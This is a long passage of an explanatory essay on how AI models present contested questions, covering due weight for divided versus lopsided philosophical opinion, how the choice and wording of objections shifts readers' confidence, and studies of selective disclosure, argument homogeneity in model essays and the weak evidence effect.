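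The last row depends on which questions count as open. One question in the *Post*'s set was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, an idea most Republicans would reject too. A model that answers "no" and gives only one side's reasons is arguably right to treat the question as settled, but the test would score it as one-sided. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. That rule is sensible for identifying political disagreements among Americans, but it would be a bad rule for the causes of climate change, where a large share of one party can be wrong about the evidence.

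Answers that mention both sides can still favour one. Without the instructions and fringe questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments substantial consideration. An answer's length mainly affects whether it includes the other side at all, and the remaining choices affect how it treats that side.

A length limit is therefore part of the balance safeguard, even if someone added it to suit a phone screen or a voice assistant. In thirty words, an assistant can argue that good lives make the world better, but it can't also add that never coming into existence wrongs no one and explain why that matters. It can use its remaining words to describe the state of opinion. "Philosophers disagree sharply about this" takes five words and tells a reader more about the debate than half an objection would.

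### Lopsided and divided questions in philosophy

Philosophers largely agree on some questions, and the PhilPapers survey gives some idea of which ones. In its 2020 edition, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 1,800 philosophers reported which views they accepted or leaned towards. About 80% favoured non-sceptical realism about the external world, the view that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. About 5% favoured scepticism, and about 7% favoured idealism, the view that reality is in some way mental.

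Opinion on Newcomb's problem is much more even. In the problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. About 39% of respondents favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one, while the rest were undecided or gave another answer. Those who favour taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave richer. Those who favour taking both reply that the money is already in place, so the open box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

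An assistant explaining Newcomb's problem should give the two arguments similar room and not announce a winner, because one side leads by only eight points and nearly a third of respondents take neither side.

Taken literally, due weight would give scepticism about one sentence in twenty, too little for a student who wants to understand the view. The sceptic argues that your experience would be the same if you were dreaming or being fed illusions, so you can't use that experience to rule out either possibility. Philosophers still teach the argument because it is hard to refute. Few accept its conclusion, but many who reject it disagree about which step is wrong.

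It therefore seems better to give a philosophical argument as much room as a reader needs to follow it, and to state in words how much support it has. An answer might explain the sceptic's reasoning in two paragraphs and also report that about one philosopher in twenty favours the conclusion. Two matching paragraphs headed "realists" and "sceptics" would mislead readers if nothing indicated how many people hold each view.

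### Whether a majority of philosophers is evidence

A designer who uses survey figures this way still has to decide when expert agreement justifies having the assistant state a view as fact. An assistant can reasonably state as fact that humans are warming the planet, because nearly all climate scientists agree. It is less clear that it should do the same with a view held by 80% of philosophers.

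One argument for giving more room to the side most philosophers favour is that they have spent years on these questions and have heard objections that a newcomer has not. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, makes the point more precise. If each member of a group is more likely than not to pick the right answer of two, and the members judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Philosophers also build reputations by defending surprising positions, so an unsurprising position that a large majority holds has survived many attempts to overturn it.

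Neither of the theorem's conditions clearly holds for philosophers. They read the same books and learn from one another, so a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. The lack of feedback that Carlsmith describes also makes it hard to check that each is right more often than wrong. If they were wrong more often, the theorem would imply that a large majority is almost certainly wrong. Scientists influence one another too, but their consensus rests on measurements that outsiders can repeat.

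The majority view also depends on whom the survey counts. In the 2009 edition, about 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. A designer who defines due weight by specialists' opinions will therefore get nearly the opposite answer from one who polls the whole profession. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, but we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

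A large majority among philosophers is probably some evidence for a view, especially when it holds across specialties and rival schools, as the majority who believe in an external world seems to. It is much weaker evidence than a scientific consensus. An assistant can report that most philosophers hold the view and give their reasons, but it should not present the view as established. The reader can then decide how much to defer to philosophers, who also disagree about that question.

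### A procedure for choosing

A designer can turn this into a sequence of checks, for the model to follow or for a reviewer to apply to its answers.

1. Write down the exact claim, and split it if its parts differ. "Does the Repugnant Conclusion refute the total view?" combines a settled point (the view implies it) with an open one (whether that is a good reason to reject the view).
2. Ask whether measurement, proof or the meaning of the terms already settles the claim. If so, state the answer and the reason for it. Mention dissent only where it is relevant, and report how little support it has.
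3. If only argument could settle the claim, find out how informed people divide, using a source other than the model. Record whom that source counted.
4. If they are divided, give each main position its best argument and no verdict. An assistant that a user has asked to argue for one side can do so, but it should mention that the dispute is live.
5. If opinion is lopsided, report roughly how lopsided it is, and explain why the majority holds its view and why the minority persists.
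6. If nobody has counted, treat the question as open and admit that the division is unknown. A mistaken verdict is harder for the user to detect than an unnecessary second side.
7. Check the answer against the length limit. If something has to go, shorten the arguments before cutting the sentence about where opinion stands.

The procedure needs a cut-off between "divided" and "lopsided", and any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary. Going by the survey figures, Newcomb's problem is clearly divided and the external world clearly lopsided under any reasonable cut-off, but many questions will be harder to classify. Publishing the cut-off at least lets outsiders argue with it. When opinion is lopsided, the wording of the answer matters as well as the numbers, since Koehler's readers were misled even when they saw exact percentages.

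Several signs suggest that an assistant has wrongly treated a lopsided question as open. The opposing paragraph may attribute its view to "some people" without citing evidence or naming anyone who holds the view. The assistant may use the same two-paragraph layout for whether vaccines cause autism as for Newcomb's problem. It may also hedge more with a user who expresses doubt about a finding than with a neutral user, or hedge more on the doubtful user's fifth turn than on the first.

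The easiest way to check whether an AI answer has presented an open question as settled is to ask for a longer answer. If the longer answer raises a serious opposing view that the short one didn't hint at, the short one was too definite. Another warning sign is a verdict that reverses when the user words the question from the other side, which auditors can check in bulk with matched pairs of prompts. Reviewers can also compare flat statements with surveys of experts. For example, if an assistant says of Newcomb's problem that "the rational choice is to take both boxes" when three philosophers in ten would take only one, it should have attributed that claim to the people who defend it.

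## Choosing which objection to raise

An assistant instructed to include an objection still has to choose which one. That choice can affect the reader's conclusion more than whether the assistant raises an objection at all.

### One rule, seven possible answers

Suppose the assistant's case for the total view has left a reader 80% confident in it, which is odds of 4 to 1 in favour. An objection's strength is how many times more likely the reader would be to meet an objection this good if the view were false than if it were true. Suppose objection A, the Repugnant Conclusion, has a strength of 6. Objection B, that never coming into existence wrongs no one, has a strength of 2, and objection C, that wellbeing is hard to measure, has a strength of 1.2. These figures are invented, but the method is standard probability. The reader divides the current odds by the strength of each objection, so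 after A the odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 6, or 40% confidence.

| Objections in the answer | Odds for the total view | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 to 3 | 77% |
| B | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| B and C | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| A | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| A and C | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| A and B | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A, B and C | 5 to 18 | 22% |

All seven answers satisfy a rule that requires an objection. An answer that raises C alone leaves the reader only three points below where a one-sided answer would, while an answer that raises A alone leaves them 40 points below. Requiring two objections would not solve the problem, because an answer could raise B and C, which together lower the reader's overall view less than A does alone.

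The gap depends on where the reader started. Someone who was undecided ends at 14% after A and 45% after C, while someone who began at 20 to 1 ends at 77% after A and 94% after C. The odds after C are always five times the odds after A.

The table's figures hold only if the reader judges each objection at its true strength, hears no reply, and draws no conclusions about objections the answer left out. The objections must also be independent, so that each counts for as much after the others as it would alone. That is probably wrong for A and B. Someone who accepts B thinks that adding a good life is no improvement, and so has already rejected a step in the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. If B counted only 1.2 to 1 for a reader who knew A, all three objections together would leave 32% rather than 22%. If B and C added nothing to A, the figure would be 40%.

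Overlap therefore brings a reader who saw only A closer to one who saw everything, but a reader who saw only C is still at 77%. Objections can also reinforce one another. A defender of the total view may reply to A that human intuition is unreliable about enormous numbers, but B involves no enormous numbers, so a reader who knows both has less reason to accept that reply. The full set would then leave the reader below 22%.

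### What the choice itself can tell a reader

Filtered evidence is evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a conclusion. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2007) explains how to reason about it using a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Every head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and every tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

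If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker reported every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The listener hears the same true sentence in both cases, but what they should believe depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

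The same reasoning applies to a reader who sees only objection C but knows there are three independent objections. If the assistant always raises the strongest objection, the two unseen ones count at most 1.2 to 1 each, and the reader should end up between 70% and 77%. If it always raises the weakest, the unseen ones count at least 1.2 to 1 each, and the reader should end up at 70% or below, with no lower limit.

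In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that a listener should grow more confident with each good point a one-sided speaker makes, then less confident when the speaker stops, because no more points are coming. Readers can apply this to a human critic who keeps raising objections until none are left, but not to an assistant that stops after one objection because it was instructed to give one.

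Courts deal with selective presentation of evidence by having two opposed sides, so that someone has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. When one assistant writes both the case and the objection, the process may not favour bringing up a particular piece of evidence.

Yudkowsky warns against using suspicion of filtering as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. For example, wellbeing is hard to measure, whatever led the assistant to mention it. Yudkowsky thinks the excuse is especially poor for people who already know a debate well, since they have probably heard their own side's best arguments and have no reason to expect better ones. People hearing one side of an unfamiliar argument have much more reason to be wary, and they are the most likely to ask an assistant to explain the total view.

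### When silence gives a source away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer assumes that anything missing is bad news, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with a simpler game. A sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more for a higher guess, and the receiver earns more for an accurate one. A sender with a 5 gains by revealing it. Silence then means 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 gains by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until silence can only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

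If readers of philosophy reasoned this way, an assistant would gain nothing by leaving out the Repugnant Conclusion. Readers would notice it was missing and assume the assistant had no good answer to it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to an answer with room for one objection. The salesman then shows the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable one shown. An assistant trying to defend the total view would likewise raise C, and a reader who understood this would assume that the unseen objections were at least as damaging. The reader's estimate would then be 70% or below instead of 77%, which is an improvement, but the reader still wouldn't know what A and B are or how much they matter.

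Both results hold only if readers can tell that something is missing. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom did not explore the case in which the buyer cannot tell how many facts the seller has. As *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) points out, later theorists showed that full disclosure can fail in that case. A source with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has nothing to report.

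A newcomer to population ethics is in a worse position than that buyer, who at least wonders what the seller knows. Someone who has never heard of the Repugnant Conclusion can't wonder why the assistant didn't mention it. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) created a similar situation in an experiment with a product that had two qualities. Some buyers knew about both, while others didn't know the second existed. The results were consistent with the theoretical prediction that information unravels only when buyers know about both qualities.

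People tend to be too trusting when someone withholds information, even when they know exactly what is missing. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, 324 people played the number game for 45 rounds. Senders revealed about 95% of their 4s and 5s but hid most of their 2s, and they benefited from hiding a 2 because receivers guessed too high. Play matched the theoretical prediction only in a version where everyone learned the true number after every round. General figures on how often senders revealed each number, given late in the session, did not have the same effect. This is discouraging for philosophy, where nobody can announce the true answer after each argument.

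Farina and Leccese tried to make the omission more obvious by giving the sender two numbers. A receiver who sees only one has strong reason to think the other is low. Senders expected receivers to infer this, and revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5% in the one-number game. But receivers still guessed about 3, the plain average, for a hidden number. An assistant that raises one objection and leaves out two is also disclosing only part of what it could, and readers may similarly assume that the missing objections are of average strength.

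Two further experiments suggest that this mistake is common. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke) found that a substantial fraction of people used only the information in front of them and ignored how it had reached them. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), senders chose which true evidence to show from a larger pool. This selection often distorted communication more than outright concealment did, and some receivers made too little allowance for it. All these experiments used numbers or other simple signals. Readers of an argument can sometimes work out a missing objection on their own, which they can't do with a hidden number, but it is unclear how often newcomers manage this.

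### Narrow selection without intent

The salesman in Milgrom's model wants to make a sale, but a language model can select narrowly without any such motive, because some arguments come up far more readily than others. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays from five leading models on the same questions. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

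An argument counted as unique if it overlapped with no other argument in a sample of up to five from the same debate and group. Of the main arguments, 65.3% of the humans' were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. So when models from five companies answered a question, nearly every argument had a close match among the other four. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% for humans and 18.4% for models.

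One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made roughly that argument. Others wrote about the religious meaning of purification rituals, or about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

Asking for variety helped only partly. Kim and colleagues told each model to produce a set of essays that differed as much as possible in their claims and reasoning. A typical model recovered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together recovered 73.9%. Together, they recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Models are therefore most likely to miss objections that few people raise, even when asked for a wide range.

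The human figures may exaggerate the contrast because the newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who will say different things. Five people picked at random might repeat one another more. Kim and colleagues also measured the variety of the arguments but not their quality, and some arguments are unique because they are bad. These caveats don't account for a figure as low as 3.4%, or for models that were asked for variety still missing nearly half of the arguments people had made.

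Training may be one cause. Kim and colleagues gave the essays to six automated evaluators, and all six tended to prefer essays with a common argument to essays with a unique one. They did so in 59% to 75% of debates, and all but one of these preferences were statistically significant. Three of the evaluators were reward models, which learn from people's preferences and can score a model's answers during its training. A developer who trains a model on such scores could unintentionally push it towards common arguments.

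These essays defended a position, so applying the results to objections takes some guesswork. Under the total view, a habit of repeating familiar arguments might do little harm at first, because A is both the most familiar objection and the strongest in the example. Readers would end up at 40%. But they would hardly ever hear B, and if every major assistant had the same habit, switching to another would not help them find it.

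Another habit in the study points towards C. Even when models and people defended the same main claim, 41.0% of the people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models' arguments tended to be general and hedged, while people more often cited a particular case or cause. "Wellbeing is hard to measure" is a general remark that an assistant could make about almost any moral theory. The study doesn't show whether familiarity or generality would matter more when a model picks an objection, and the answer may vary by thesis.

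### Accurate summaries that shifted opinions

Kim and colleagues studied what models write, so their results don't show whether a model's ordinary choices affect readers. Shu, Karell and colleagues tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). They used short summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

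The 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the American population, read about both events. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had written three factually accurate versions, one in response to an ordinary request, one with a deliberately liberal framing and one with a deliberately conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

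| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The ordinary summaries moved readers by a tenth of a point, about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues told the model to act as a historian and teacher when writing the ordinary summaries, but its summaries leaned the same way under a simpler instruction and on a range of similar events.

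The result for ordinary summaries is fairly weak. The researchers found no significant effect among liberal, moderate or conservative readers when they analysed each group separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured there being no effect. They had deliberately chosen little-known events. Karell says in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that summaries of famous events like the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. He suggests that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but the study did not test this.

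The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of which facts the summaries emphasised, because they also differed in tone and wording. Wikipedia, though a convenient comparison, isn't neutral either. The experiment does show that checking every sentence for accuracy is not enough to rule out steering. This matters for philosophical objections because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with A, B or C. Most users also know less about population ethics than about famous historical events, so they are closer to the readers in this study than to people with settled opinions.

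### Better ways to choose, and what they cost

Users can often detect narrow selection by asking for more objections. Suppose an assistant defends the total view and raises objection C. If it then produces the Repugnant Conclusion when the user asks for five more objections, it could have raised a far better one first. Another sign of narrow selection is an objection that applies equally to the thesis's main rivals, as C does. Neither test will reveal objections that the model never produces. To find those, an auditor needs a list from another source.

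The obvious remedy is to include several objections. In the example, all three together bring the reader to 22%, where someone who knew the whole debate would be. A tight word limit may not leave room for them, though, and the remedy works only if the objections are distinct. If an assistant presents the Repugnant Conclusion twice in different words and the reader counts it as two objections, the odds fall to 4 to 36, or 10%, lower than all three real objections would justify. A model that keeps returning to the same few arguments could easily do this. One precaution is to choose objections that attack different steps in the case for the thesis, as A and B do.

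A designer can also gather objections from several models, as Kim and colleagues did with five. That costs more, and the pooled set still missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made. When the models were asked for variety, 40% to 52% of their arguments, depending on the model, matched nothing any human writer had said. Some of those may be good new arguments, but someone who knows the subject has to sort them from the filler.

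If there is room for only one objection, the assistant can say how it chose. "This is the objection philosophers discuss most" is much more informative than "one objection is". But it is hard to find a rule that is both useful and possible to check. Choosing the strongest objection is the most useful rule, but the reader must trust the assistant's judgment, and a model's explanation of its own choice may not match what produced the choice. If the rule is to choose the most discussed objection, anyone can roughly check the choice against an encyclopedia, but the rule excludes little-known objections, however good they are.

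Choosing an objection at random from a published list is easy to audit and favours no objection over another, but it still favours the thesis because each reader misses the other two objections. If equal numbers of readers see A, B and C, their average confidence in the thesis is 61%, compared with 22% if they had all seen all three.

Another approach is to list several objections briefly and let the user choose which one to discuss. The user then knows about the objections the assistant doesn't explain. But newcomers have to choose from one-line descriptions of arguments they don't yet understand, and some will pick the one that threatens their opinion least. Whoever writes the list also chooses which objections to include. And if the user ignores the list, the assistant will have named objections without explaining any of them.

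The easiest remedy is a note on what the answer left out, which makes readers aware of the omission, as Milgrom's result requires. But a badly worded note could confuse them. In a closer look at their results, Li and Schipper found that some sellers had naively drawn attention to the quality buyers didn't know about, which confused the buyers. A note that reads only "see also the Repugnant Conclusion" could confuse a newcomer in the same way. A usable note would explain that, on the total view, a vast population with barely good lives can be better than a small one with wonderful lives. Even then, if readers behave like the receivers in the number games, they will treat an objection they have only heard named as about average, which would seriously underestimate A.

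For most answers, the best compromise is probably to explain the strongest objection the designer knows of, say how it was picked, and mention each of the others in one plain sentence with an offer to explain it. For the total view, that means explaining A in full and mentioning B and C. The reader might end up between 40% and 22%, depending on how much the short mentions influence them. Mentioning B also lets the reader ask about it, which a reader told only about C would not know to do.

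## Stating the objection at full strength

An assistant that has chosen the Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to the total view can still remove nearly all of its force by wording it poorly. Philosophers who study argument call one form of this a straw man, a distorted version of the opposing view that is easier to defeat than the real one. An assistant would build one by writing that critics accuse the total view of obliging everyone to have as many children as possible. Critics actually object to which outcomes the view ranks as better, not to a duty to have children.

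In 2006, Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described a subtler fault, the weak man, in which the speaker reports a real argument accurately but picks a poor one and lets the audience assume that the other side has nothing better. Objection C (wellbeing is hard to measure) becomes a weak man when an assistant presents it as the main worry about the total view. In 2011, Aikin and John Casey added the hollow man, in which the speaker invents both the view and the people who hold it. "Some critics say that happiness is worthless" would probably be a hollow man, since it is hard to think of a critic of the total view who says so.

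A reader can expose a straw man by looking up what the critics wrote, and a hollow man by asking who the critics are. A weak man passes both checks, so only a reader who knows of a better objection can catch it.

### One objection in two wordings

An assistant can also pick the best objection, report it truthfully and still make it feeble. Here are two statements of objection A, each about forty words long:

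> One objection to the total view is that it can have counterintuitive implications in some unusual cases. Some people are uneasy with the idea that a very large population might be preferable to a smaller one, although intuitions vary.

> On the total view, a world of ten billion people with wonderful lives would be worse than a world with a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living, because the number of people would make up for everything they lacked.

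The feeble version is true, but it leaves out how poor the lives in the larger population are, and the objection depends on that detail. Without it, a reader may picture a large population living as well as the small one, which many people would happily call an improvement. The feeble version also hedges ("can have", "might be") about an implication that both sides accept, and it reports a feeling where the strong version describes a consequence that readers can judge for themselves.

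The earlier reader starts out 80% confident in the total view. If they find the weak version of objection A no stronger than objection C, their confidence falls to 77%, instead of the 40% it would reach with the strong version. An auditor who records only which objection appeared would give an answer with the weak version the same score as one with the strong version.

### When weak evidence backfires

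Stating an objection weakly could even lower a user's belief in it. In 2011, after five experiments, Brown University psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that a weak argument for a claim can lower belief in that claim, a finding known as the weak evidence effect.

One of their public policy questions, quoted in Brown University's account of the research, was whether at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants first read about a bill, already passed by the Senate, that would give buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit. They thought the outcome less likely than participants who read nothing about the bill, even though other people, shown the bill on its own, rated it as evidence in favour. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) quotes another question, about whether Afghanistan would have a stable government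 in five years. Participants thought this less likely after reading that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops to help with security.

A third experiment put money at stake. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) reports that 98 people from around the United States took part online about a month before the 2010 congressional elections. All of them read that the elections were coming, and some also read that a Colorado newspaper had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race. They then rated the chance that Republicans would win the House. The average rating was 56.3 out of 100 among those who had read about the endorsement and 64.8 among those who had not, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013).

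Participants could also choose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House. Those who knew of the endorsement were less likely to gamble. The gamble paid more on average if the chance of a Republican win was above one in three, and both groups' average ratings were well above that. The Republicans won the House, although Frazier lost.

Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the one cause they have just read about and forget the others. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* explains how the probabilities should combine. For example, a newly mentioned cause might produce an outcome 10% of the time, and all other causes together might produce it 60% of the time. If the causes work independently, the chance that none of them produces the outcome is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, so the outcome has a 64% chance. A person who is told nothing may think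 of the other causes and say 60%, while someone who is told about the new cause and considers little else may say something much nearer 10%.

An objection is an argument that the thesis is false. If a weak objection lowers belief in that claim, it raises belief in the thesis. Sloman drew a similar lesson for political rhetoric, suggesting that one might undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument. A balance safeguard that produces weak objections would do this even if nobody intended it.

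Such a safeguard could even be worse than none. Fernbach and Sloman think that people who get no evidence come up with their own reasons, which they probably find more convincing. A reader who sees only the case for the total view might wonder whether a huge, miserable population could really be better than a small, happy one, but might not raise that question after being told that "intuitions about such cases vary."

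This extension to philosophy involves some guesswork. The participants were predicting events, which have causes, whereas nothing causes the total view to be true or false. It seems plausible that a named objection crowds out unnamed ones as a named cause does, but the election and policy questions don't establish this. Some of the original questions are also open to doubt. A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the research, pointed out that a credit as small as $250 suggests Congress had little enthusiasm for electric cars. Participants who noticed this had a good reason to lower their estimates.

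### Working out what the speaker left unsaid

The commenter's point is that evidence can reveal more than its face value. A reference letter that praises only an applicant's taste in ties hurts the applicant for a similar reason, because a referee with something better to report would have reported it. Psychologists call this the faint praise effect. Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues showed that a modified version of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, predicts when it will occur. On this account, a reader who thinks less of the applicant after reading the letter is reasoning well.

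Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, apply the same idea to persuasion and test it with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge chooses "longer", and the other earns one if the judge chooses "shorter". Each contestant sees all five sticks and shows the judge one. The judge knows what both contestants want.

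Their model builds up the judge's reasoning in stages. It begins with a literal listener, who treats the stick as if it had been picked without any motive. Write *L*₀(goal | *u*) for the probability this listener gives to the contestant's preferred verdict after seeing stick *u*. Next comes the contestant, who tends to choose whichever stick would most impress the literal listener. If *w* is the actual set of five sticks, the probability of showing stick *u* is

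$$P_S(u \mid w) = \frac{L_0(\text{goal} \mid u)^{\beta}}{\sum_{u' \in w} L_0(\text{goal} \mid u')^{\beta}}$$

β measures how strongly the contestant wants to persuade. When β is zero, the contestant picks a stick at random, and as β grows, the contestant becomes almost certain to show the most favourable one. Because of the sum in the denominator, the chance of showing any one stick depends on the others in the set. If the set contains a 9-inch stick, a contestant arguing for "longer" is unlikely to show a 6-inch one.

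The last stage is a pragmatic listener, who knows how the contestant chooses and reasons backwards from the choice:

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here *P*(*w*) is how likely the listener thought each set of sticks was beforehand. If the listener expects the strongest available evidence, *P*<sub>S</sub> is 1 for any set in which *u* is the strongest stick and 0 for any set that contains a stronger one. The listener therefore rules out every set with a stick stronger than *u* and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

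Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, and any length from 1 to 9 inches is equally likely. A literal listener expects the other four sticks to average 5 inches, which makes the expected average of all five 5.2. A listener who assumes that 6 inches was the longest available expects the other four to lie between 1 and 6 inches and to average 3.5. The expected average of all five is then 4, which is below the 5-inch midpoint, so for this listener the 6-inch stick is evidence for "shorter".

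Barnett and colleagues analysed the answers of 723 people who had passed attention checks. Participants first took the contestants' place and stated which sticks each contestant would show, in order of priority, from a set measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They then acted as judges and recorded their belief on a slider after seeing a stick. About two-thirds (485 people) had expected a contestant to lead with the strongest stick. For them, weak evidence backfired. After seeing, for example, a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average belief in that contestant's verdict was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The same evidence had almost no effect on the other 238 people, who had expected something weaker and whose average was 50.1.

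The experiment measured people's expectations rather than changing them, so some other difference between the groups, such as motivation, could explain part of the gap. Asking participants to think like a contestant just before they judged one may also have prompted the inference. And every participant knew that no stick could be longer than 9 inches, whereas a newcomer to philosophy has no comparable scale for judging an objection.

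### Two explanations that may both be right

Fernbach and his colleagues had considered whether people take weak evidence to mean that no stronger evidence exists. According to their abstract, the second of their five experiments ruled out this explanation of their results. They concluded that people were making a mistake, while Barnett and colleagues argue that an apparent mistake can be a sensible inference about the speaker.

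The findings are compatible because the researchers studied different situations. In the Stick Contest, somebody with a known goal chose the evidence. The election question only mentioned an endorsement, and few people would take one newspaper's opinion of one candidate for the best available evidence about the whole House. Barnett and colleagues accept that the inference may not be the only cause of the effect. Fernbach's second experiment indicates that weak evidence can backfire without the inference, and the Stick Contest indicates that the inference helps predict whose beliefs will move the wrong way when a persuader is involved.

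People may also hold evidence to a minimum standard and count anything below it against the claim, whoever supplied it. Barnett and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. Their own best model did only modestly better, by treating people who expected the strongest stick differently from people who didn't. A minimum standard alone doesn't explain why those groups would differ.

The explanations call for different design fixes. If a weak objection crowds out the reader's other thoughts, the assistant should mention the other objections too. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* reports experiments in which people often ignored alternative causes whose presence was uncertain, but gave close to the correct probabilities when told whether each alternative was present. If readers instead infer from a weak objection that no better one exists, the assistant has to avoid giving them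 that impression. A single weak objection under a confident heading could cause both problems.

### How a promise makes a weak objection worse

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the total view and trusts the assistant's promise to show "the strongest objection". The reader doesn't know whether a strong objection exists, but puts the probability at 0.6 if the view is false and 0.2 if it is true. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The assistant then shows only a weak objection, which on its own counts 1.2 to 1 against the view.

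Because the reader trusts the promise, they conclude that no strong objection exists. The absence of a strong objection has probability 0.8 if the view is true and 0.4 if it is false, so it favours the view by 2:1. This raises the reader's odds from 4:1 to 8:1, and the weak objection lowers them to about 6.7:1. After reading an objection to the view, the reader has therefore become more confident in it, going from 80% to about 87%.

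A reader who already knew that other objections existed could only become less confident because of them. A newcomer is also finding out whether any strong objection exists, and wrongly concludes that none does.

A reader who expects no such effort from the assistant doesn't draw this conclusion and ends at 77%. Most readers are probably somewhere in between. The table shows where they end up, depending on how likely they think the assistant is to show a strong objection if one exists.

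| Reader's trust that a strong objection would appear | Confidence after the weak objection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 100% | 87% |

Trust of only about 38% is enough to cancel the weak objection, leaving the reader at 80%. With any more trust, the objection helps the thesis.

The reader's reasoning is sound. If the assistant keeps its promise and finds only a weak objection, the reader should become more confident, because a thorough search found nothing serious. If it finds a strong one, the reader's confidence should fall to 57% on the same figures. The promise makes the objection more informative if kept and more misleading if broken.

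Other labels can have the same effect. The label "This is the objection philosophers discuss most" is true of the Repugnant Conclusion, but when it is placed above the weak wording, readers may think that philosophers have discussed nothing better. Telling readers how the assistant chose the objection is still useful, as long as the objection is well put.

Some readers may draw the inference without any label. Barnett and colleagues note that faint praise is damaging only when the source seems to know the subject, since an uninformed referee's silence means little. Many users will assume that an assistant has read nearly everything written on population ethics. If it gives a weak objection, they may therefore conclude that the literature contains nothing stronger. They may be less likely to conclude this if a friend gives the same objection. But a user who sees the assistant as an advocate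 for the total view should infer much less, because they will expect it to criticize the view only gently.

### AI partners told to argue at full strength

Some designers ask for a steelman, the strongest honest version of an opposing case. *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three AI partners on the topic of whether individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change. The steelman partner argued against the user's position as strongly as it could, the Socratic partner asked questions about the user's reasoning without offering arguments, and the neutral partner gave balanced information.

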